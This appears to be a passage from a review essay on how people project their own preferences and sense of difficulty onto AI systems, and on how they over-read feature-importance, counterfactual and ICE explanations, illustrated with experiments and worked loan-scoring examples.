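Pᵢ = α + ρ · Xᵢ + εᵢ

Pᵢ is person i's prediction, Xᵢ is how far her own choice was above or below the average, α is the average prediction and εᵢ is the part of her prediction that the line doesn't explain. The slope ρ measures self-projection. It would be 0 if people ignored their own preferences when predicting the chatbot, and 1 if any difference between people's choices came with an equal difference between their predictions.

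The estimates ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in one of the sharing problems, and all were statistically significant. In the sharing problem in the table, ρ was 0.35, so a person who gave away 20 tokens more than average expected the chatbot to give about 7 more. The chatbot's choice did not depend on who was predicting it, so these differences in prediction reflected the participants and not the system.

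People had made their own choices only minutes before predicting the chatbot's, so they might simply have repeated their numbers. The new problem, about sharing 200 tokens, tested this because participants had made no choice of their own in it. Those who had been generous in the other sharing problems still predicted a more generous chatbot. Their choices in those problems explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in predictions, while their choices in the two betting problems explained less than 4%. This suggests that people projected their generosity onto the chatbot, and that a preference for large numbers is unlikely to explain the result.

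In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of the chatbot's. On average across the problems, self-projection onto the chatbot was 0.87 times as strong as onto people, with ratios for individual problems from 0.63 to 1.24. But predictions about people were much more accurate. These participants gave a stranger an average of 20 tokens out of 100, and predicted that others would give 24. People seem to have used themselves as a guide to about the same extent in both experiments, but their own choices were a better guide to other people than to GPT-4o.

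People who used generative AI at least two days a week did not project significantly less than others, and their predictions were no more accurate. A newer model may make choices closer to what people expect, which would reduce anthropomorphic projection. But He and colleagues expect self-projection to persist whenever people with different preferences predict the same system's choices, because their predictions cannot all be right.

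Their theoretical model shows how self-projection could harm someone who lets a system choose for her. Suppose the system always makes the choice that suits the average person, and her own ideal choice is a distance θ from it. Her loss from handing over the decision is θ², but she expects it to be only (1 − ρ)² · θ². With ρ at 0.4, roughly the middle of the estimates, she expects 36% of the true loss and will delegate some decisions that she would do better to make herself. People with very unusual preferences can avoid this mistake because even their reduced estimate of the loss is large enough to deter them from delegating. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the experiment did not measure delegation.

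### Predicting a classifier with feedback

The participants in the money experiment did not find out what the chatbot had chosen until they had finished, so they had no chance to correct themselves. Bos and colleagues (2019) did look at whether people learn to predict a system, in this case an image classifier. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, reports that people in the earlier study did not learn to predict the classifier over several trials and tended to attribute aspects of their own visual perception to it.

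In the follow-up, 149 people looked at 60 pictures, mostly of sport, in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they decided whether it was about baseball, predicted whether the classifier would label it as baseball, and then saw the classifier's answer. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in each block.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 20, single pictures throughout | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
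| Correct predictions out of 20, similar pictures added from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Participants who saw only single pictures would have done better by assuming that the classifier always agreed with them. They classified about 98% of the pictures correctly themselves, so predicting their own answer every time would have scored about 14. Instead, they tried to work out when the classifier would disagree with them, and often guessed wrong. They did not clearly improve over time either. Everyone saw the same pictures in the first block, so any improvement after it may only mean that those pictures were harder. Scores then fell between the second and third blocks, whose order the researchers varied.

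Their comments suggest why they guessed wrong. People mentioned bats, gloves, uniforms, crowds and playing fields, and one pointed out that a soccer ball is much larger than any ball normally seen in baseball. A person could reasonably rule out baseball for that reason, but the classifier worked from 4,096 numbers computed from each picture, none of which had to represent the size of a ball. These participants seem to have projected their reasons more than their answers. They expected the classifier to go wrong where the cues they used themselves were missing or misleading. Related research finds that people also project their sense of which questions are hard. Some participants revised their ideas. One decided that the field and uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves.

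From the second block on, the other group also saw the four pictures most similar to each new one according to the classifier's own features. This improved their predictions when most of these pictures belonged to the category the classifier was about to choose, and worsened them otherwise. By the third block, these participants were clearly better than the others at predicting the classifier, though hardly better than someone who always expected it to be right. They were also slightly less confident in their predictions.

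Seeing the neighbours unexpectedly made participants' own classifications less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. Only 56% of those who saw one picture's neighbours classified it correctly, compared with 99% of the other group. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people may have "mechanomorphized" themselves, judging the pictures more as the classifier did.

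### Feeling that one understands a machine

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found in *The Human Black-Box* that people project more onto other people than onto algorithms. They asked about 400 people how well they understood the way a decision maker judges whether a prisoner would reoffend if released. Some were asked about a judge and others about an algorithm. People who gave a rating straight away averaged 5.35 out of 7 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Those who first had to explain the process in writing averaged 3.22 and 3.03. Having to explain the process therefore removed much of the apparent advantage of understanding a human. The pattern was similar when the human was a recruiter assessing video interviews or a radiologist reading scans.

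Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people feel they understand a judge because they imagine making the judgement themselves. In a second experiment, they told half of the participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether someone will reoffend, and the other half that ordinary people are bad at it. This changed how well participants thought they understood both their own way of judging and the judge. Their ratings for the judge averaged 4.64 in the first group and 3.76 in the second, while their ratings for the algorithm were nearly the same, at 3.96 and 3.99. Participants' ratings of how well they understood themselves correlated at 0.760 with their ratings for the judge and at 0.478 with their ratings for the algorithm. The weaker correlation could reflect some projection onto the algorithm, or just a habit of giving high or low ratings to everything.

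In a third experiment, people who first described how they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding of the radiologist at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for people who had not. Describing how they differed from an algorithm did not lower people's ratings of their understanding of the algorithm in the same way.

These results need not contradict those of He and colleagues, who found that self-projection onto a chatbot was nearly as strong as onto people, because the two experiments measured different things. Bonezzi and colleagues asked how well people felt they understood a process, and someone who knows nothing about an algorithm can simply give a low rating. He and colleagues asked for a numerical prediction and paid for accuracy. A person who has no idea how a chatbot decides must still predict something. Her own choice is the easiest starting point, so she can project it onto the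 chatbot without feeling that she understands the chatbot.

The systems also differed. Bonezzi and colleagues described specialised software that assesses prisoners, job applicants or scans, whereas the chatbot in the money experiment answered in ordinary language and acted for a human user, which may have made it seem more like a person. Neither team asked the same people both to rate their understanding and to predict the system's decisions, so it is plausible but untested that the results differ because the teams measured different things. It is also unclear from these experiments whether people who are confident in a task project more.

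A third measure is how people explain a machine's behaviour, and they seem to explain machines and humans in much the same way. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animated traffic scenes. The researchers told half of the participants that the car was self-driving and called it just a "car" for the rest. Other participants then rated how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and the ratings did not differ between the two versions. The instructions partly encouraged such explanations, since one question asked why the car acted as it did "to reach its goal". But even when participants only had to describe the car's actions, 38% of their answers contained phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "in order to".

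Gyevnar and colleagues caution that people may talk about a machine's goals for convenience, without believing that it has a mind. Someone who says that a self-driving car slowed down to let pedestrians cross may know that it is a machine, but she may still expect it to slow down wherever she would.

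## Guessing where a system will succeed from a few answers

People who predicted a chatbot's choices used their own choices as a guide. Someone deciding whether to give a system a task must instead predict whether it will get the task right, usually after seeing only a few of its answers. It is natural to generalise from those answers as people do when judging one another, for example by assuming that someone who cannot add up a shopping bill probably cannot do calculus either.

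### One scale of ability and one of difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection and build it from two assumptions. Under the first, the Ability Model, a person or system has a single level of ability, a, within a field such as mathematics, and each task has a single level of difficulty, d. The chance of success, p(a, d), has three properties:

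- It does not fall as ability rises.
- It does not rise as difficulty rises.
- Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

The last property is that the ratio of a strong agent's success rate to a weak agent's, p(a₂, d) / p(a₁, d), grows with difficulty. The ratio of their failure rates, (1 − p(a₂, d)) / (1 − p(a₁, d)), is lowest for easy tasks, because strong agents hardly ever fail them. (Dreyfuss and Raux print the inequality for failures the other way round, but their explanation and predictions require the direction given here.) Test designers use models of this kind to grade students.

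The second assumption is the projection itself. Users know how hard a task is for people, d_H, but not how hard it is for the system, d_S, so the difficulty they perceive is a mixture:

d_perceived = w · d_H + (1 − w) · d_S

The weight w runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). Dreyfuss and Raux derive w by assuming that a user has a vague impression of which tasks are hard for the system and combines that impression with what she knows about people. The vaguer the impression, the closer w is to 1, so a wider explanation gap should produce more projection.

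Suppose the sheep farmer thinks that her classifier is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong one to label 98% of easy photographs and 70% of hard ones correctly, and a weak one 80% and 30%. To her, a sheep in full view is easy and a lamb half hidden by a wall at dusk is hard. The classifier now calls a sheep in full view a goat. A strong system would make that mistake 2% of the time and a weak one 20%, so by Bayes' rule the chance that hers is strong becomes:

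(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.09

Her estimate for the next hard photograph drops from 50% to 0.09 × 70% + 0.91 × 30%, or about 34%. Other single answers would have moved her less:

| What she sees | Chance that the classifier is strong | Expected success on the next hard photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| A failure on an easy photograph | 9% | 34% |
| A failure on a hard photograph | 30% | 42% |
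| A success on an easy photograph | 55% | 52% |
| A success on a hard photograph | 70% | 58% |

Her reasoning is sound if the same photographs are hard for the classifier as for her. But if the classifier responds to grass and the sheep was standing on bare rock, that photograph was one of the hardest for it, and a lamb on pasture at dusk may be easy.

### Predicting ChatGPT on school mathematics

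To test whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics and science test. They measured each question's difficulty as the share of online test-takers who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly. It failed around 20% of the questions at every level of difficulty, so how hard a question was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

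The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants attempted each question themselves and earned a bonus for accurate estimates. They expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right but only 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Estimates for a person fell from about 85% on the easiest questions to 30% on the hardest.

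The slope may have been gentler for ChatGPT because people thought that machines are good at mathematics, and an able agent's performance should fall less as questions get harder. The gentler slope could instead mean that people only partly projected, but the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans had almost the same slope as those judging ChatGPT.

Participants next saw one answer to a different question and revised their estimate for a hard question. The published regression implies that a success on a very hard question raised estimates for ChatGPT about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one, and that a failure on a very easy question lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. So participants did lower their estimates more when ChatGPT failed an easy question, but a question's difficulty affected their estimates more when ChatGPT answered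 correctly.

Projection can lead users to hand over the wrong tasks. Someone who believes a system has a single level of ability will assume that if it beats people at hard questions, it must also beat them at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a user who projects fully never settles on using a system for just one of two kinds of task, even when that is the best plan.

Their experiment used grade-school and high-school questions. People answered 78% of the grade-school questions and 23% of the high-school questions correctly, while the AI scored 66% on both, so the best plan was to use the AI only for the high-school questions. In the main sample, 117 participants delegated 60 questions one by one, saw each result, and then chose who should answer a final batch.

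| How the researchers presented the AI | Used the AI for both kinds | Chose the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| As "Morgan", with a humanlike logo | 34% | 55% |
| As a "black box" | 15% | 73% |

Over half of the people who worked with Morgan still found the best plan. Full projection would have prevented this, so either they projected only partly or 60 results were enough to correct them. The evidence that choices improved is also weaker than the evidence that over-use fell. An earlier sample of 309 people, who were not told which questions came from which school level, showed only the fall in over-use.

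### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

People can assume that a system shares their sense of what is similar, as well as their sense of what is hard. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a stock of answers that staff have checked, so its mistakes are typically good advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get an answer about whether to install the seat in the front or the back, or about the best brand of baby food. Neither helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

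Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with good answers and then two with useless ones. Half saw useless answers that other parents had rated as fairly understandable mistakes. The rest saw answers that were just as useless but stranger. The stranger answers reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more.

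Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes and 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, but that is only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in link choices is stronger evidence. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and users find most of its answers helpful. A parent can at least see immediately that advice about baby food doesn't help with buying a car seat.

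### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise without first assuming a scale of ability. They call what they measured the human generalization function and write it as b(x | x′, f):

- f is the system.
- x′ is a question that the person has seen the system answer, and f(x′) is the answer it gave.
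- x is a new question.
- b(x | x′, f) is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the system will answer x correctly, given what she saw it do with x′.

Before seeing any answers, a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly is b(x | f). The effect of seeing one answer is the difference between this belief and the person's belief afterward. Survey participants gave an estimate for an unnamed language model, saw how a model had answered another question, and then estimated again. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

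For most randomly paired questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. It distinguished those pairs from the rest with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. People's generalisations thus depend on the content of the questions, and BERT's predictions suggest that wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones.

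People may use a system's performance in physics to predict how it will do in mathematics, but not its performance in mathematics to predict how it will do in literature. Dreyfuss and Raux explain that people see some abilities as more closely related than others, which limits how widely the Ability Model applies.

People seem to generalize further after longer experience with one system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. People who estimated its accuracy 10 percentage points higher than others did at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Within a task, participants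 revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Biswas and colleagues consider the carry-over between tasks irrational, which seems too strict. The participants could not know that the accuracies were unrelated, and some carry-over makes sense if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

### A better system that does worse in use

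These beliefs matter because people use them to decide which questions a system gets. Vafa and colleagues write h(x | f) for the share of use that goes to question x, and t(x, f(x)) for the quality of the answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Performance in use is then:

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. Here the mix depends on what people believe about the system, so a system can lose by giving them the wrong idea. In the researchers' example, system A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. System B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. With 100 questions of each kind, the results might look like this:

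| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| Correct in single-variable calculus | 0 | 0 |
| Correct in multivariable calculus | 0 | 100 |
| What the user concludes | It can do arithmetic | It can do all of this mathematics |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Correct answers in use | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

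B is at least as good as A on every question and gives the user 100 more correct answers, yet its accuracy in use is lower. If a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a correct one does good, the two systems are equally useful. B is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight language models by comparing the models' answers with BERT's predictions of what people would believe. Assuming users rely on a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's beliefs best, scoring 0.569. With a 99% threshold, which penalises misplaced confidence far more heavily, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379. But the top score at that threshold, from the much smaller Alpaca, was only 0.392, and nobody in the study used the models for real tasks. The example shows that a better system can do worse in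 use, but these small differences are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

### Newer experiments and newer systems

The systems behind these findings date from 2023 and 2024. A later experiment only partly supports the idea that mistakes on easy tasks reduce users' reliance on a system more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

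More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 and then 21. People who saw easy errors bid 23 cents and those who saw hard errors bid 25, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). Easy errors did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). The diagrams were all fairly simple, with three to seven boxes, so the gap in difficulty was much narrower than in the mathematics experiment. Participants also saw ten results rather than one, which may have let them notice the pattern of errors and rely less on assumptions.

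Human difficulty often still predicts what systems get wrong on exam-style questions, but this depends on the kind of task. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that mathematics problems people had graded as harder were generally harder for models too, with exceptions in geometry and algebra. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately for those that human experts judged easier. The relationship can be weak, though. On two medical licensing exams, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.33 and 0.39 between how difficult questions were for people and the signals in models' answers.

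On other tasks, models do worse at what people find easier. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models and found that they added small numbers perfectly but did poorly at counting the zeros in a large grid, a task economists regard as less demanding for people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) tested models on 85 visual puzzles, such as tracing a tangled rope from end to end. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

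Everyday reasoning has similar traps. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes models that recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away because it is close, even though the car has to get there. The best of 12 models avoided such traps in 54.8% of 1,145 questions. The researchers selected questions that made models fail, so this figure is a poor guide to how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

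The mismatch therefore persisted in leading models into mid-2026, though there was also a good deal of overlap. Later models may pass these particular tests, but *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives a reason to expect mismatches elsewhere. It found that the internal activity of language models contains information about which questions they will get right, and that the measure of difficulty found there differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty.

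### When the inference is sound

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection an error. A typical user does not know whether her task resembles anything in the training data, and how well people would do on it is at least a starting point. She could instead learn about each task separately, but that would take many more trials, and she might give up on a useful system in the meantime. Where human difficulty predicts the system's mistakes, as in *SciPredict*, ignoring it would make her predictions worse.

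Guessing from a few answers where a system will succeed misleads users when the tasks they have in mind are hard for the system for different reasons than they are for people. It can also mislead them when two tasks require the same ability in people but separate abilities in the system. For example, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) mentions models that can define a concept such as metaphor but do badly at recognising examples of it, which would be easy for someone who understood the definition.

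The sheep farmer can safely generalise from one mistake on an easy case if dusk, distance and stone walls confuse the classifier as they confuse her. She cannot safely do so if the classifier responds only to the ground, though she may take a long time to find out. If the animals that are hardest to see are usually among the rocks, her sense of difficulty would predict the classifier's mistakes quite well until she moved the flock.

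## What people read into partial explanations

Users would have less to guess if a system came with explanations of its answers. Researchers in a field called explainable AI have developed many ways of producing them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which some kinds of explanation helped people predict a system's answers, while others had no effect or were associated with worse predictions.

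One likely reason people read more into an explanation than it contains is that any explanation covers only part of what a system does. A user with a question the explanation can't answer may fill the gap with an assumption and believe the answer came from the explanation. An entirely correct explanation can therefore leave someone with a false mental model.

### What three common explanations can answer

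A hypothetical lender uses a system to score applicants from 0 to 100 and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who scores 42 might receive any of three local explanations, which concern her score alone. A global explanation would describe how the system behaves across all applicants.

A feature importance explanation divides her score among the features, which are the facts the system uses, such as her number of open loans. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the average score and gives each feature a contribution, φ, so that everything adds up:

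her score = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

If the effect of one feature depends on another, SHAP averages the difference the feature makes across all combinations of the others. The result is usually a bar chart showing which features moved a person's score furthest from the average and whether each raised or lowered it. The chart doesn't show what would happen if the person changed one of them.

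A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different decision, such as having one fewer loan. A rejected applicant can learn from it what she could change to get approved, but not how much each feature contributed to her score or what would happen if she went further than the suggested change.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) explanation is a curve that plots the score the system would give an applicant as one of her features changes and the others stay the same. It shows whether a higher or lower value of that feature would help her, and by how much. It does not show how her features rank by their contribution to her current score, because it varies one feature at a time and does not compare her with the average applicant.

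### A correct chart and a wrong conclusion

Suppose that the system uses only the number of open loans, x:

score = 60 − 2(x − 5)²

The score peaks at 60 for someone with five loans and is lower for people with fewer or more. The training data might produce this pattern if people with few loans had no track record and people with many were overstretched. The average score across all applicants is 50.

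An applicant with eight loans scores 60 − 2 · 3² = 42. The number of loans is the only feature, so its contribution is the whole difference from the average score, 42 − 50 = −8. She sees a negative bar next to "number of loans", concludes that she should raise the number, and takes out a ninth. Her score falls to 60 − 2 · 4² = 28. Closing one of her eight loans instead would have raised her score to 52 and got her approved.

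Another applicant has two loans. He also scores 42, his contribution is also −8, and his chart looks exactly like hers, but a third loan would raise his score to 52. Neither applicant could tell from the chart whether more loans or fewer would raise their score. The contribution measures how far the score is from the average, but the effect of a change depends on the slope of the curve at the applicant's current number of loans, which is −12 points per loan at x = 8 and +12 at x = 2. An ICE curve would show both applicants that the score rises and then falls as loans increase, and which side of the peak they are on.

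People can misread ICE curves in a different way, by taking a steep curve as a sign that a feature was important to the decision. Suppose the score also includes 2(p − 90) points, where p is the percentage of payments an applicant has made on time. The average applicant pays 90% on time, so the average score is still 50. If the woman with eight loans also pays 90% on time, her score is still 42, with −8 from her loans and nothing from her payment record. Yet her ICE curve for payments climbs from 2 points at 70% to 62 points at 100%, so anyone who makes this mistake will blame her payment record for the rejection.

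A counterfactual could mislead her in the same way. Paying 94% on time would give her exactly 50 points, so a method that looks for small changes might suggest that change. She could easily infer that her payments were the problem, although they were average.

### Nine people and one rejected applicant

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people to look for such misreadings. None had formal training in machine learning, and all had applied for a credit card before. They read about "Alex", who applied for a higher credit limit and scored 31 when he needed 50. The system was a neural network with six features, including the number of loans and the rate of on-time payments.

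Participants saw a feature importance chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for Alex, one at a time. They had two minutes to study each explanation, then answered four questions using only that explanation and described how they reached each answer. None of the three explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions. The table shows how many participants inferred an answer that the explanation did not support.

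| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score? | Within scope | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did the current value of a given feature raise or lower his score? | Within scope | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value of that feature raise or lower his score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Within scope |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | Within scope | Within scope |

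Participants mostly read correctly what each explanation showed. When an explanation could not answer the question, they made an unsupported inference in 34 of 63 cases. Their reasons match the mistakes in the loan example. One participant wanted to increase three features because their contributions were negative. Another thought the payment rate affected the result most because it had "the steepest curve". A third reasoned that if the counterfactual required a feature to increase, its current value must have been lowering the score.

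All nine also assumed that Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants. Popular tools similarly generalize from single cases to the whole system. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) points out that they average the size of local methods' scores over all the training data and present the result as a global ranking of features, although local methods are not designed to give a global view.

The table may slightly understate the problem. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi counted participants as correct when they added up the gains from several ICE curves to reach 50, but this is safe only if the features do not interact, because each curve varies one feature and holds the others fixed. The table may also overstate the problem, because a question such as "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that there is an answer, and some participants may have felt obliged to give one. The interviews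 are better evidence of how people reason beyond an explanation than of how often they do.

### Adding more explanations

If participants had made mistakes only because they lacked information, they should have corrected them once they had it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested this by showing the three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the information needed to answer all four questions.

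The dashboard did not reliably change people's minds. Participants tended to settle on one explanation that they found intuitive and use it for everything. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the feature importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. But a feature with a strong effect is likely to have both a steep curve and large contributions, so the two will often agree, and their agreement is weak evidence that the method is sound. Another participant could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the feature importance chart, so relied on the ICE curves alone.

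Participants then chose one explanation to examine further with a chatbot. The chatbot used a language model to work out what they wanted to know, then ran a suitable explanation method on the system. This made the right information easier to get, but participants often kept their earlier inferences. One read a feature importance explanation and still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. Another insisted on using ICE curves to rank features because they also showed what would happen after a change. A third was confused when a global ranking differed from Alex's own.

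The chatbot answered people's questions without mentioning that their first explanation could not answer those questions. They learned more but had no reason to give up what they had already inferred. However, all nine participants went through the stages in the same order, so the study cannot show whether people who start with a dashboard would make fewer mistakes than people who first form a view from a single chart.

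### Leaky explanations

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations leaky, meaning that they leave out information about how they were made that users need to interpret them correctly. The word comes from software engineering, where a leaky abstraction is a simplification that hides details its users sometimes need to know.

Limited scope alone does not make an explanation leaky, because the user may never ask for more. The bar of −8 is adequate for an applicant who wants to know whether her loans put her above or below the average. It becomes leaky when she asks whether to take out another loan, because she then needs to know that the bar compares her with an average and does not show how another loan would change the prediction.

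*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined what happens when developers sort a numerical feature, such as age, into bands. The predicted category changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but the SHAP explanation changed materially in a large majority of cases. Two people could receive the same decision but noticeably different SHAP charts because of a technical choice that neither chart shows.

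### Confidence about what was never stated

Participants in the interviews might have chosen "cannot tell" if the researchers had offered it as an answer. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did offer it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning algorithms. The systems used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person was at high risk of a disease.

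The researchers used only simple systems whose workings they could inspect in full, so that every explanation was certain to be accurate. Each participant saw four types:

- a global feature importance chart;
- a decision surface, which maps how the prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed;
- a counterfactual in one sentence;
- the model architecture, meaning the complete equation or decision tree.

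For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled one statement and left the other open, so the correct answer for the open one was "cannot infer". One open statement, shown with a feature importance chart, was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

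| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the published regression.)

People were therefore worse than chance at recognising what three of the four explanations did not specify. Prior beliefs may be one reason. The statement about BMI and insulin agrees with what many people believe about health, so a participant could have judged it true without using the chart.

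The results of Xuan, Small and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also easier to over-interpret. People often read too much into the decision surface and the feature importance chart, which were the easiest to understand, but they misread the model architecture nearly as often, even though it was the hardest. Only the counterfactual was clearly less misleading. Participants who understood more of the stated information also did no worse on what the explanations left open.

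Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On stated information, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong, for all four types. But on information the explanation left open, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than people who correctly chose "cannot infer", although the difference was statistically significant only for feature importance and model architecture. Some of this gap may arise because people who choose "cannot infer" are already expressing doubt and may therefore give a lower number. Even so, users could not have relied on their confidence to tell when they had gone beyond the explanation.

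Xuan, Small and colleagues suggested that combining explanations that cover one another's gaps might help. The dashboard in the later interviews did this, but the results, described above, were disappointing.

### The feeling of having understood

An explanation can also make people feel that they understand the system as a whole. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's method for measuring the illusion of explanatory depth to SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders using a system that used seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a repayment. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with red cells for features that raised the predicted risk and blue cells for features that lowered it. Participants could also view other requests and test invented ones.

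Forty people took part in moderated video calls, and 107 took part online on their own. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7.

| Average self-rating after... | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
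| seeing which answers were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. They had learned something, but much less than a rating of 4.6 or 4.75 would suggest on a scale where 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features.

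Writing an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings of their own understanding, as it did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. It made no significant difference to the online group's ratings, and those participants noticed the limits of their understanding only when they saw their results. They had also spent less time exploring the explanations they were shown, an average of 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8 in the moderated group.

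The experiment is stronger evidence that people overrated their understanding than that the explanations caused them to. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and that rating rose by only 0.42 points after the explanations. No group took the test without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. Some of the final drop in ratings may also come from disappointment at a low mark on a difficult test.

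Six of the moderated participants thought aloud while they explored, and their comments show how they moved from single cases to a theory of the system. Some assumed that increasing a feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction, the assumption that misled the applicant with eight loans. When they found cases that violated it, they judged the system illogical. All six realised that features could interact, but they often misjudged how much this mattered.

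Interactions between features are easy to misjudge because SHAP splits their effects into separate contributions. Suppose being self-employed and living in a rural area together raise the predicted risk by 12 points, but neither raises it alone. SHAP gives each feature 6 points when the baseline is an applicant with neither. A lender who takes the 6 points to be the effect of self-employment would expect the same increase for a self-employed person in a city, where the true effect is zero. Chromik and colleagues cite a remark that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk as an example of a rule that left out another feature that influenced the prediction.

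### Data scientists and their own tools

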